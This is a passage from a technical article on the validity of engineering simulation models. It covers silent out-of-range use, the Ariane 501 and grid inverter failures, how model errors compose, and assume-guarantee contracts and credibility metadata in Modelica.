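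The published bound is too small. Heating a beam nearly a metre long from 290 to 350 K lengthens it by about 0.7 millimetres, which the simple formula omits. In the user's narrower range of conditions, the two formulas differ by at most about 0.3 millimetres, so the model still meets the requirement by this measure. But the bound covers only the formula's error. The user knows the force, stiffness and dimensions only within limits, and across those limits the formula gives extensions from 3.4 to 5.7 millimetres.

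A more serious problem with the context is that every beam in it would break if made of ordinary structural steel. The cross-sectional areas run from 100 to 150 square millimetres, so even the smallest force on the thickest beam produces a stress of 667 newtons per square millimetre, and this steel breaks at roughly 400 to 600. Both formulas assume that the steel stretches elastically and never breaks, so comparing them could not reveal the problem. Malak and Paredis offered the beam only as an illustration and acknowledged that treating the detailed formula as perfectly accurate was a strong assumption. But the same risk arises whenever a developer measures a model against a more detailed one, which Van Mierlo and colleagues allow as a substitute for real experiments.

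If repeated measurements scatter, a probability may be more suitable than a fixed bound. Malak and Paredis recommend probabilities where random variation dominates and intervals where the error comes mainly from missing knowledge, such as an effect that the developer left out. The metric in Dvurecenska (2018) gives the probability that a model's predictions represent reality under the conditions of the experiment that supplied the data. If that experiment was run at 50 °C, an engineer who wants to use the model at 70 °C has to infer whether its predictions hold there.

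One possible way to judge a model's validity under untested conditions is to measure how far they are from those of past validation experiments. Cederbladh and colleagues use a similar idea to decide when to reuse simulation results. If a simulated train does not stop within 400 metres, their software can treat 401 metres as similar enough to reuse the answer without a new run. They assume that the models are already valid, but engineers could apply the same idea to validity. For instance, 150 °C is 6 degrees above a temperature at which the constant resistor model passed a test and 30 degrees below one at which it failed.

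With several factors, the distance needs a common scale, since 10 degrees and 1 megahertz cannot simply be added. One solution is to weight each factor by the error it can cause. If the error changes by at most L₁ per degree and L₂ per megahertz, then for untested conditions that differ from a tested case by ΔT and Δf,

untested error ≤ tested error + L₁·|ΔT| + L₂·|Δf|

Suppose a test of the copper winding at 37 °C found an error of 4 percent. With L₁ at 0.4 percent per degree, the error at 39 °C and the same frequency is at most 4.8 percent, still within a 5 percent tolerance. If the engineer never thought of frequency and left out the last term, the formula would give the same 4.8 percent for a winding at 39 °C that carries a 100-megahertz signal.

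## What happens when a component is used outside its range

An engineer who overlooks an influencing factor may unknowingly use a component outside its validity frame. The simulation may then stop, print a warning, give an obviously absurd result, or give a plausible but wrong one. A *silent violation* is use outside the validity frame that produces no error or warning, whether the result is absurd or plausible.

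### Four outcomes from one equation

A heat pump uses electricity to move heat from the outside air into a house's heating water. Its coefficient of performance, or COP, is the heat it delivers divided by the electricity it uses. The COP falls as the lift, the temperature difference between the air and the water, increases. Suppose a pump has a true COP of 120 divided by the lift in degrees. A developer measures it at lifts of 30 and 40 degrees, finds values of 4 and 3, and draws a straight line through them:

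COP = 7 − 0.1·lift

Between the two measurements, the line is never more than about 2 percent too high. On colder days the lift is larger, and the line becomes less accurate. For a pump that uses 3 kilowatts of electricity, the results are:

| Lift (degrees) | COP in the model | True COP | Heat in the model (kW) | True heat (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
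| 60 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 75 | −0.5 | 1.6 | −1.5 | 4.8 |

If the developer adds an error-level assertion that the lift must stay between 30 and 40 degrees, the simulation stops on the first cold day. With a warning-level assertion, the simulation prints a message and continues with the wrong COP. A good message lets the user tell what kind of limit they have crossed. An example in CoSApp's *Validation*, a guide to a Python tool for simulating systems, prints one message for a value that a design rule forbids and another for a value at which "the model has not been tested".

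Without an assertion, the simulated pump removes heat from the house at a lift of 75 degrees, and anyone who plots the heat flow will notice the error. At 50 degrees the pump delivers 6 kilowatts instead of 7.2, which looks reasonable, and an engineer might order a larger pump than the house needs. At 60 degrees it performs no better than an electric heater, which would make a specialist suspicious, but someone else might accept the result.

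### Why wrong results often look plausible

Most component equations are simple formulas, such as straight lines and powers, that continue smoothly past the edge of the validity range. The heat pump model's error is only 1 percent at a lift of 41 degrees and 6 percent at 45. The result becomes absurd only when the lift is far outside the range, and many simulations never go that far. Some formulas never give an absurd result. The resistor model that Van Mierlo and colleagues ran without self-heating gave a current that was too high but looked plausible. A high-degree polynomial fitted to many measurements often swings wildly outside its range, which makes the problem easier to spot.

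The equations for the connections also still hold. All the heat that leaves the simulated pump enters the simulated house, even when the amount is wrong. An engineer who checks the whole model's energy balance will therefore find no discrepancy.

A control system can hide the error further. Suppose a thermostat adjusts the pump's electrical power to keep the house at 20 °C, and the house needs 7.2 kilowatts of heat at a lift of 50 degrees. The simulated temperature is correct, but the pump uses 3.6 kilowatts of electricity in the simulation and only 3 in reality. An engineer who compares only the indoor temperature with measurements would conclude that the model is accurate.

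### A filter that worked only in simulation

Van Mierlo and colleagues demonstrated a silent violation with a high-pass filter, a circuit that passes high-frequency signals and weakens low-frequency ones. Engineers express the weakening in decibels:

attenuation = 20·log₁₀(V_out/V_in)

At 0 decibels, the output voltage equals the input voltage. At −3 decibels it is about 71 percent of the input, and at −20 decibels it is a tenth. The filter had to reach −3 decibels at about 460 hertz and pass higher frequencies at full strength. It had to work with signal frequencies from 0 to 1 megahertz, amplitudes from 0.1 to 100 volts and air temperatures from 20 to 50 °C. The requirements did not strictly specify how steeply the output should fall below 460 hertz.

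An automated search designed a circuit from ideal models of one resistor, one capacitor and one inductor, choosing their values and connections. The simulated response matched the requirement almost perfectly. Van Mierlo and colleagues then built the circuit from real parts, and its measured response differed significantly from the simulation.

They checked the resistor's validity frame for the cause. The current through the filter's resistor exceeded the ideal model's limit, which corresponds to 48.1 volts in air at 50 °C. They concluded that the frequency was also outside the frame, since the filter had to work at up to 1 megahertz.

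The problem was predictable from the requirements. In the simplest high-pass filter, the signal passes through a capacitor and the output is the voltage across a resistor. At high frequencies, nearly all of the input voltage is across that resistor. A sine wave with an amplitude of 100 volts heats a resistor as much as a constant 71 volts, well above this resistor's limit of 48.1 volts. The search program had no information about the resistor's limits. If it had compared the current in each candidate circuit with the frame, it could have rejected the design before anyone built it.

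For the redesign, Van Mierlo and colleagues considered two options. The search could keep the simple models and accept only circuits in which they stayed within range, which might require more components, or it could use more detailed models, which have wider validity ranges but may take longer to simulate. The new design was a second-order filter, whose output falls more steeply below the cutoff. They simulated it with detailed resistor models, and this time the measured response was similar to the simulated one.

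Because the redesign changed both the circuit and the resistor model, the study does not show how much of the improvement came from using the validity frame. A direct test would be to simulate the original circuit again with the detailed resistor model, but the study does not report one. If the result matched the measurements, the resistor would explain the failure.

Self-heating alone may be too small to explain the discrepancy. In the study's simulation of a single resistor, it raised the resistance by about 7 percent. In the simplest high-pass filter, this would change the output by at most 0.6 decibels, which would be hard to see on the study's 70-decibel plot. The actual circuit also contained an inductor, so the effect could have been larger near some frequencies. But the inductor and capacitor models were ideal too, and either part could have contributed to the discrepancy. A real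 inductor, for example, has resistance and capacitance in its winding.

### Ariane 501

Reused software, like a reused physical model, can fail outside its range. Ariane 501, the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The rocket measured its orientation and motion with an inertial reference system, a unit with its own sensors and computer, and carried a backup with identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the system's design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, particularly the software.

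Part of this software aligned the unit before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

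The alignment code calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 4's trajectory kept the number safely below this limit. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The backup unit's computer shut down, and the active unit's computer did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

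Engineers wrongly assumed that this number would always fit in 16 bits. They had looked for conversions that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and believed that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this. The source code did not explain the decision, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that the amount of documentation had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

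The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The project had information about both the software's limit and the new rocket's flight path, but apparently nobody compared them.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, engineers could have exposed the failure on the ground by putting the inertial unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated accelerometer signals for an Ariane 5 flight. The project did run many simulations of the complete flight, but it replaced both inertial units with specially written software modules. These component models evidently did not include the overflow. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's real software with the actual trajectory. A written statement of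 the unit's limits might also have revealed the problem. The Board recommended making such a statement mandatory for every mission-critical device.

The software detected the overflow and stopped, so the violation was not silent. Stopping is usually the safest response in a design simulation, because the engineer can correct the model and run it again, but in flight it left the rocket without guidance. The specification required a shutdown after any exception because the designers were thinking of random hardware faults, which a backup can handle. The backup ran the same software, so it failed for the same reason. If the software had capped the number at 32,767 and continued, the alignment result would have been wrong, but the rocket did not use that result after lift-off.

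The corrective measures in the European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) included switching off the alignment function after lift-off, no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault, and testing the unit's electronics with real trajectories. The agency also promised to improve the exchange of information, so that those responsible for each unit would know how the rocket would use it and those responsible for the rocket would know how the unit could fail.

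### Grid models that missed fast inverters

Planners who connect a new solar or wind plant to a grid simulate how it will respond to short circuits and other disturbances. They mostly use phasor models, which rely on the same approximation as the Modelica library's quasi-static circuits. The approximation works well for many studies of conventional power stations, whose heavy rotors change speed slowly. Solar plants, batteries and many wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic devices that can react within milliseconds.

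On 9 May 2021, a failed surge arrester caused a short circuit at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas. A breaker cleared it within a twentieth of a second. The station lost 192 megawatts, but solar plants up to 200 miles away lost another 1,112, according to *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and its regional counterpart, Texas RE. The solar plants' own protection and control systems had switched inverters off or reduced their output, even though the short circuit had not disconnected any of the plants from the grid.

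NERC and Texas RE list nine causes of such losses in this event and earlier ones, and conventional phasor simulations can accurately represent only one of them. One reason is the time step, typically a quarter of a cycle, or about 4 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid. Some inverters switch off because of a voltage peak shorter than one cycle. Others lose track of the wave's timing. They follow it with a control circuit called a phase-locked loop, which most phasor models leave out. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulations follow the wave itself and can represent eight of the nine causes.

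The failed assumption was that phasor models included everything that could make a plant switch off. NERC had known for years that this was doubtful and had already published four reports on similar events in California. The inverter manufacturers had programmed the protections, but most plant owners did not know their plants had behaved abnormally until grid authorities contacted them. According to NERC and Texas RE, EMT studies before the plants were connected should have identified all these problems.

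ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, had electromagnetic transient (EMT) models for 15 of the 18 affected solar plants but had not validated them. For several plants, neither the phasor model nor the EMT model had shown the tripping in standard quality tests. The models appeared to lack the inverters' actual protection limits and logic. An EMT study with the same models might therefore have missed the same failures, so planners also needed to compare the models with real inverters.

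Ramasubramanian, Baker and colleagues at the Electric Power Research Institute warn that engineers often overlook the difference between the limits of a simulation method and the limits of a particular model. The 2016 blackout in South Australia illustrates this difference. *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report by Australia's energy market operator, describes how tornadoes damaged three transmission lines and caused six voltage dips within two minutes. Turbines at eight wind farms were set to cut their power if the number of dips in that time exceeded a limit. When it did, the grid lost 456 megawatts of wind power in less than seven seconds. The connection to neighbouring Victoria then overloaded and switched off, and about 850,000 customers lost electricity.

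AEMO had not known about the setting because none of the wind farm models it had received included it, according to InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017). A phasor model could easily have represented this limit, since counting voltage dips over two minutes does not require a short time step. AEMO found that the turbines could ride through individual disturbances, so a test with a single dip would not have revealed the omission. Planners would have needed to test repeated dips on the real control system or ask for a complete list of its protection settings.

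Inaccurate models of inverter-based plants are still a problem. NERC's alert *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) reports that major events since 2016 have caused more than 15,000 megawatts of unexpected losses in total. Planning studies did not predict these events, and NERC could not reproduce them in its own studies. NERC urges plant owners to obtain manufacturers' reports that compare each model with measurements of the real product, and to track firmware updates, which can reset a plant's controls to factory values. A model that was accurate when the plant opened could become invalid after such an update.

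In February 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* made some checks of this kind mandatory. Planners must compare their system models with the grid's actual behaviour at least every 24 months. According to Texas RE, a separate NERC project on EMT models, which includes revising the standard for connection studies, was on hold in August 2026.

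These comparisons cover only conditions that have already occurred, so the wind farm models in South Australia could have passed one every two years until a storm caused enough voltage dips in quick succession to reveal the problem. Before the blackout, the operator had generally used recorded events to judge how the turbines responded to faults, and nobody had reported a problem with repeated dips.

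## How validity carries over when components are connected

Engineers usually validate components one at a time, since a resistor is much cheaper to test than a power station. But a system built from valid components is not necessarily valid. Showing that it is requires extra information about how strongly the components affect one another.

Much of the theory comes from defence simulation, where researchers distinguish syntactic from semantic composability. *Syntactic composability* concerns whether components can be connected and run together. *Semantic composability* concerns whether models "can be composed and remain valid" (Morse, 2004, *Data and Metadata Requirements for Composable Mission Space Environments*). A Modelica tool rejects connectors that do not match, but it has no comparable check for validity. Morse reports that a working group of simulation experts listed validating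 composed models among the obstacles to reuse. Uhrmacher, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication*, still named composition "beyond syntactical coherence" as a research goal.

### How valid components form an invalid system

One component's output can take another outside its validity range. For example, the straight-line heat pump model is accurate to about 2 percent at lifts between 30 and 40 degrees. Suppose an engineer connects it to an accurate model of radiators that need water at 40 °C when it is 0 °C outside, and half a degree hotter for every degree below that. At −10 °C the radiators need water at 45 °C, so the lift is 55 degrees, and the pump model gives a COP of 1.5 instead of 2.2.

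The combined model is accurate only at outdoor temperatures from 0 to 6.7 °C, a range that appears in neither component's documentation. With the same pump model but older radiators that need water 10 degrees hotter, the range becomes 6.7 to 13.3 °C, which overlaps the first only at 6.7 °C.

Some approximations are valid only when the whole system behaves in a certain way. In their work on assembling models automatically, Falkenhainer and Forbus (1991) introduced "operating assumptions" to state such conditions, for example that the system is in steady state. A static pipe model may be accurate in a heating system that changes slowly, but a single valve that opens and closes every few seconds can invalidate it.

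Parts can also affect each other in ways that no connector represents. For two 10-millihenry coils connected in series, the models give a total of 20 millihenries, and each model may be almost perfect for a coil on its own. But if the coils sit close together, part of each one's magnetic field passes through the other, and the schematic doesn't show this coupling. With a coupling of 20 percent, the real total is 24 or 16 millihenries, depending on which way round the coils are.

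A simulation usually assumes that an interaction is absent unless someone has specified it, as in the falling-body model. This saves work, since 20 types of object form 190 pairs of different types, and many of those pairs may not interact. But Spiegel and colleagues warn that this default can cause trouble when someone connects components for the first time and forgets to specify how a pair interacts. Modelica similarly sets a connector's flow to zero if nothing is attached to it.

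Two components can agree on a variable's name and unit but not on what it refers to. In *Composability*, Davis (2006) gives the example of "the temperature", which could mean a surface temperature, an average along a path into the ocean, or the air temperature on a battlefield. Modelica's thermal connector has the same ambiguity. Its single temperature is that of the whole body in the heat capacity component, but that of the surface in the convection component. In a quenched steel ball, these differ by tens of degrees.

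Davis also points out that the assumptions of two components can be consistent but wrong. Two pipe models that both assume cold water are compatible with each other, but both are inaccurate in a hot system. King's program for comparing lists of assumptions would find no conflict between them.

### Formal results on composing models

Mikel Petty and Eric Weisel developed a mathematical theory of semantic composability. Mahmood (2013), in *A Verification Framework for Component Based Modeling and Simulation*, summarises it. A model is a computable function, meaning that a finite procedure can calculate its output from its input. A simulation runs this function repeatedly and passes stored values from one step to the next. If the output of model g is the input of model f, the composed model is

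h(x) = f(g(x))

Composing two computable functions always gives another computable function, so the composed model exists whenever one model's output fits the other's input. Mahmood adds that "there is no guarantee that the resultant will be a useful model". In the theory, a composition is valid only if its simulation stays close to that of a *perfect model*, whose outputs exactly match observations of the real system.

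Connecting valid component models does not guarantee a valid system model. Suppose a motor model predicts the winding's temperature to within the tolerance of 1 °C. Its output goes to an exact model of a thermal cutout, a switch that stops the motor above 100 °C. If the real winding peaks at 99.5 °C and the simulated one at 100.4 °C, the real motor keeps running while the simulated motor stops, even though both component models are valid.

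In *Theory and Practice for Simulation Interconnection*, Page calls this kind of case "anti-emergent", meaning that two models each satisfy an objective but their combination does not. A system model can also be valid when its component models are not. If two 100-ohm resistors in series are modelled as 110 and 90 ohms, each model is wrong by 10 percent, but the total is correct. An engineer who validates only the total will not notice the errors until someone replaces one of the resistors.

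Page also describes results showing that finding a set of components that meets a list of objectives is NP-complete, even if the component descriptions contain everything needed to judge a combination. For all known methods, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A library with 50 optional components has about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, so exhaustive search is impractical, though a sensible schematic greatly narrows the choice.

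Checking a single composition can also take a lot of computation. *An analysis of the cost of validating semantic composability* (Szabo and Teo, 2012) compared four approaches on a queueing model with 1,000 components. A method that accounts for the timing of events needed seven times as much computation as Petty and Weisel's, which ignores timing. Petty and Weisel's theory also has a more basic problem. It compares the composition with a perfect model, and an engineer who had a perfect model would not need the composition.

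Some people overstate the theory's conclusions. In a mailing-list discussion (Waites, 2021), a colleague recalled, without giving a reference, a proof by Petty that nothing can be said about whether a composition of two valid models is itself valid. Waites thought this was very likely true in general but gave exceptions for models with special structure. One is a system whose rate of change is the sum of two effects, each with its own model. Alternating between the two models in short steps approximates the combined system, and the error shrinks as the steps get shorter.

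For instance, suppose a heater warms a tank by 1 degree per minute, and the tank cools by 1 degree per minute for each degree it is above room temperature. The tank should settle at 1 degree above room temperature. If a program runs a heating model and then a cooling model over each 0.1-minute step, the tank settles at 0.95 degrees above, measured after the cooling model runs. With 0.01-minute steps, it settles at 0.995. Shorter steps reduce only the error from running the models separately, so they will not correct a heating model that has the wrong power.

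Engineers can also test the composed model directly. *Towards Semantic Model Composition via Experiments* describes a prototype that stores properties of a model's behaviour along with the conditions under which they hold. When someone combines models of predators and their prey, the software generates experiments to check whether the properties still hold. These experiments can reveal that combining the models has changed a model's behaviour, but comparing the combined model with real animals still requires data.

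### Error bounds for components in series

With some information about each component, an engineer can calculate how large the combined error could be. Suppose component 1 feeds component 2. Let ε1 be the largest error in the output of component 1's model, and ε2 the largest error in the output of component 2's model when it receives the correct input. Let L2 be the sensitivity of component 2's model, the most its output can change per unit change in its input. Then

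system error ≤ L2·ε1 + ε2

If model 2 received the real output of component 1, its result would be wrong by at most ε2. In the simulation, it receives the simulated output, which differs from the real one by at most ε1. That difference changes the result by at most L2·ε1, and in the worst case the two errors have the same sign and add up.

A thermal model predicts the temperature of the 100-ohm copper winding to within 5 degrees, and the resistor model converts temperature to resistance at 0.4 ohm per degree. If the resistor model is accurate to 0.3 ohm when it receives the correct temperature, the resistance in the combined model is wrong by at most 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 = 2.3 ohms. The thermal model accounts for 2 ohms of this, so a more accurate resistor model would hardly help.

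In a long chain, the error bound depends heavily on the sensitivities. If ten components each have an error of 1 percent of the same full scale and every sensitivity is 1, the total error is at most 10 percent. At a sensitivity of 0.5, each component halves the errors it receives, and the total stays below 2 percent. At a sensitivity of 2, the bound exceeds 1,000 percent and is useless. The thermal cutout is an extreme case because, near 100 °C, an arbitrarily small change in temperature switches its output from on to off. L2 therefore has no finite value, and the formula gives no bound.

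The bound also requires component 2's real input to be within the range where ε2 was measured. If the resistor model's range ends at 80 °C and the simulated temperature is 77 °C, an assertion on the simulated temperature passes. But the thermal model can be wrong by 5 degrees, so the real winding may be at 82 °C, where nobody has established that the resistor model's error is below 0.3 ohm. The simulated temperature therefore has to stay at or below 75 °C, 5 degrees inside the limit.

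### Error bounds in a feedback loop

Physical components rarely form a chain in which each affects only the next. A Modelica connector carries both a potential and a flow, so connected components usually affect each other. For example, a battery's voltage drives current through a lamp, and that current lowers the battery's voltage. An error in either model therefore affects the other, which in turn affects the first.

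Let e1 and e2 be the errors in the two outputs once the loop has settled, and let L1 be the sensitivity of component 1's model. Each component adds its own error to the one it receives:

e1 ≤ L1·e2 + ε1

e2 ≤ L2·e1 + ε2

Substituting the first line into the second and collecting the terms with e2 gives

e2 ≤ (L2·ε1 + ε2)/(1 − L1·L2)

provided that L1·L2 is less than 1. The numerator is the series bound. The denominator accounts for the error going round the loop again and again, a little smaller each time. With L1 = 0.9, L2 = 1 and both errors at 1 percent, the series bound is 2 percent but the loop bound is 2/0.1 = 20 percent.

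A drying oven with heat recovery has these sensitivities. A heater warms the air by 10 degrees, and a heat exchanger preheats the incoming air by recovering 90 percent of the outgoing air's temperature above the room. If T is the temperature above the room at the heater's outlet, then T = 0.9·T + 10, so T is 100 degrees. If both models are 1 degree too high, the simulated equation is T = 0.9·T + 1 + 11, which gives 120 degrees. Two errors of 1 percent therefore produce an error of 20 percent, which equals the bound. An exchanger that recovers 89 percent instead of the modeled 90 would account for one of them. At 95 percent recovery, the same one-degree errors could produce an error of 40 degrees.

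The bound is often pessimistic because it assumes the worst combination of signs. In the battery and lamp, a higher current lowers the voltage, which reduces the current again. For a linear loop of this kind, the denominator is 1 + L1·L2, so with the same numbers the error is at most about 1.05 percent. An engineer who knows the signs can therefore get a much tighter bound. If L1·L2 is 1 or more, the general formula gives no bound, but a loop with opposing signs may still have a small error.

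The error bound holds only while the disturbed signals stay within the components' validity ranges. Suppose the simulated oven settles at 100 degrees and the exchanger's validity range ends at 110. The simulation gives no warning because 100 is within range. But the bound allows the real oven to be anywhere from 80 to 120 degrees, and above 110 the exchanger's error may exceed the 1 degree assumed in the calculation. The engineer has to check that the whole interval from 80 to 120 is within range, or the 20-degree bound is unsupported. For signals that change over time, L1 and L2 also have to hold for every signal that can occur, including signals at any frequency where a component resonates.

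### Assume-guarantee contracts

The range checks in these examples were easy to do by hand. For larger systems, engineers can write them as *assume-guarantee contracts*. A contract is a pair (A, G), where the assumption A is what a component requires of its surroundings and the guarantee G is what holds when that requirement is met. Both are sets of behaviours, and a behaviour gives the value of every variable throughout a run. A component satisfies its contract if every behaviour it can produce within A is also in G.

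Take the winding again, with two contracts:

- *Thermal model:* if the air is at most 30 °C, the winding is at most 50 degrees warmer than the air. The limit of 50 degrees includes the model's own error.
- *Resistor model:* if the winding is at most 80 °C, the resistance is accurate to 1 percent.

Before combining contracts, the engineer *saturates* them by replacing each G with G ∪ ¬A. Here ∪ means "or" and ¬ means "not", so the new guarantee is "G holds, or the assumption has failed". The thermal model's guarantee becomes "the winding is at most 50 degrees warmer than the air, or the air is above 30 °C". Saturation makes explicit that the component guarantees nothing when its assumption fails, without changing what the component has to do.

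For saturated contracts, Braun and colleagues, who draw on earlier contract theory, give the combined contract as

G = G1 ∩ G2

A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)

where ∩ means "and". The system's guarantee is simply that both components' guarantees hold. Its assumption has two parts. A1 ∩ A2 contains the behaviours in which both components have the surroundings they need. The term ¬(G1 ∩ G2) adds the behaviours in which a component breaks its guarantee. Users don't have to rule these out, because they are the component's fault.

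Four behaviours show how this works:

| Air | Winding | Resistance error | In A? | In G? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 70 °C | 0.5% | Yes | Yes | Everything works |
| 25 °C | 90 °C | 0.5% | Yes | No | Thermal model breaks its contract |
| 25 °C | 70 °C | 3% | Yes | No | Resistor model breaks its contract |
| 40 °C | 100 °C | 5% | No | Yes | Air is too hot, so nothing is guaranteed |

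If both components satisfy their contracts, the user only has to keep the air at or below 30 °C. The thermal model then guarantees that the winding stays at or below 80 °C, as the resistor model assumes, so the resistance is accurate to 1 percent. Without saturation, the formula would wrongly put the last row in A, because the winding there is 60 degrees warmer than the air. That would count as a broken guarantee even though the thermal model guarantees nothing when the air is at 40 °C.

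If a higher current makes the winding up to 70 degrees warmer than the air, the combined contract changes. With air at 30 °C, the winding could now reach 100 °C, which is outside the resistor model's range. To be sure the winding stays at or below 80 °C, the user has to keep the air at or below 10 °C. The user can calculate this limit before running the simulation.

Feedback loops need more care because each contract can assume what the other guarantees. Suppose one contract guarantees at most 120 ohms if the winding is at most 77 °C, and the other guarantees at most 77 °C if the resistance is at most 120 ohms. Together they do not ensure that either limit holds. A winding that stays at 300 °C and 209 ohms breaks neither contract, because both assumptions fail. The formula correctly leaves this behaviour out of A, so the user has to show separately that it cannot occur, for instance because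 the winding starts cold and cannot cross either limit on its own.

### Choosing models for driving simulations

Braun and colleagues propose contracts for tests of self-driving cars. A manufacturer may have thousands of test cases and several models of each sensor, vehicle and road user, so experts can't choose a suitable combination for every test by hand.

In their method, each model has a contract whose assumption describes the conditions in which the model is valid and whose guarantee describes how accurate it is there. Each test case also has a contract, whose assumption contains the scenario's conditions and whose guarantee contains the accuracy needed for a credible result. One suggestion is to require enough accuracy to tell whether the test passed. If a car must stop at least 1 metre from a pedestrian and the simulation gives 1.3 metres, an error of up to 0.2 metres still means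 a pass, but an error of up to 0.5 metres could mean a pass or a fail.

The software would then work through these steps:

1. Check that units and data types match and that no variable has two sources.
2. Choose a model for each component and combine the contracts.
3. Check whether the combined contract *refines* the test case's contract, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less.
4. If it does not, try another combination. If several pass, use the one that needs the least computation.

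A simple "bicycle" model of a car, which treats the two wheels on each axle as one, could replace a detailed mechanical model wherever it is accurate enough.

The same algebra can specify a missing model. Its quotient operation takes the contracts of the test case and the existing models and gives the contract that a new model would have to satisfy. Suppose a test needs the winding's resistance to within 2 percent when the air is at most 25 °C. According to the original thermal model, the winding then reaches at most 75 °C. The quotient is therefore a contract for a resistor model accurate to 2 percent up to 75 °C, and the developer doesn't need a wider range or greater accuracy for this test.

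Braun and colleagues also suggest generating monitors from the contracts. A monitor checks the values recorded during a run against the contract's conditions and reports which variable violated a condition and when. It can catch a model that leaves its range because of a programming mistake or an undiscovered gap in the range.

They demonstrated the method only on an example with two unnamed components, one of which has two alternative models, and no physical equations or numerical limits. They did not configure or run a driving simulation, and they leave whether the method works for real models and test cases to future research. Someone would also have to write a contract for every model and test case, which they recognise as a new problem of scale.

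The method also assumes that the connections between models have no effect of their own. Braun and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when two computers run parts of the simulation and exchange data over a network. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 1 metre during a 50-millisecond delay, so the delay alone could change whether it stops in time. They suggest tracking such delays or giving the connection its own model.

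### What contracts cannot fix

A contract can't protect against an assumption that nobody wrote down. Before combining contracts, the software extends each one to cover all the variables in the system. If a contract does not mention a variable, the extended version accepts every value of it, whether the variable makes no difference or someone forgot to include a condition on it. The resistor model's contract mentions temperature but not frequency, so in a system with a 100-megahertz signal it still guarantees 1 percent accuracy.

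Couplings without a connector cause the same problem. Even when both coils satisfy their contracts and the rules are applied correctly, the resulting total of 20 millihenries can differ from the real value by up to a quarter. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that any description of the conditions in which self-driving cars operate is incomplete, so the contracts are incomplete too.

Components are easier to combine when their developers agree on shared assumptions in advance. Spiegel and colleagues cite Sullivan and Knight, who built a fault-analysis tool of several million lines from large existing packages in about one person-week. They explained that "if components are to be composable, they have to be designed for it". For example, shared rules could require every coil's contract to state a minimum distance from other coils, but someone would first have to recognize the need for that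 rule.

Contracts also cannot establish that a guarantee about reality is true. "The resistance is accurate to 1 percent" compares a model with a piece of hardware, and only measurements of that hardware or of similar parts can support it. A monitor has only simulated values, so it can detect that the simulated winding has passed 80 °C, but not that the real resistance at 60 °C differs from the simulated one by 3 percent.

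The more contracts a system relies on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If each of 100 contracts independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37 percent. Ordinary contracts cannot express these probabilities, and Braun and colleagues suggest probabilistic contracts for future work.

Engineers therefore still need some measurements of the assembled system. Measuring the two coils after they are mounted would show the 24 millihenries even if no one had thought of magnetic coupling. The result would apply only to that layout, because moving one coil by a centimetre could change it.

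## Validity data stored with a model and checked in operation

Measurements of an assembled system help the next user of a model only if the results are passed on with it. In *Continuous Development and Management of Credible Modelica Models*, Gall, Otter and colleagues (2021) point out that a customer who receives a model from a supplier usually loses access to the repository containing its history. They suggest keeping a text file in the model's folder that summarises its requirements, data sources and validation. A simulator cannot check a run against such a file, so they also asked for a way to state a model's domain of validity in the Modelica language itself.

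### Where a parameter value came from

The Credibility library is a free Modelica package from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that attaches background information to individual parameters. Version 0.3.0, which DLR's *Credibility Library* documents, works with the current Standard Library. According to OpenModelica's *Parameter credibility*, each parameter becomes a record that holds its value along with information on traceability, uncertainty and calibration. For the copper winding, the record could contain:

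| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | 100 ohms |
| Traceability | Measured, with a reference to the test report |
| Uncertainty | 99 to 101 ohms |
| Calibration | Empty, because nobody fitted the value to other data |

OpenModelica's *Traceability information* lists six possible sources for a value: unknown, estimated, provided by a data sheet or supplier, computed by other software, measured, or calibrated. For a calibrated value, the record should also contain everything needed to repeat the calibration. A user could then see that the winding's resistance was fitted at 77 °C and would know not to rely on that value for a cold start.

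Otter and colleagues, in *Towards Modelica Models with Credibility Information* (2022), ask for at least a nominal, a lowest and a highest value for every uncertain parameter. The limits apply even to bell-shaped distributions, which could otherwise occasionally give a resistor a negative resistance. Some parameters are whole curves, such as friction at different speeds, and choosing each point at random could produce a jagged curve that no real part has. They therefore draw one random number per simulation and use it to move the whole curve up or down between its limits. This method cannot represent a part whose friction is unusually high at low speed and unusually low at high speed.

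The records describe parameters, not equations. If the model ignores temperature, the real resistance of a hot winding can be far outside the recorded 99 to 101 ohms, even though that range was measured correctly at 27 °C.

### A shared format for uncertainty

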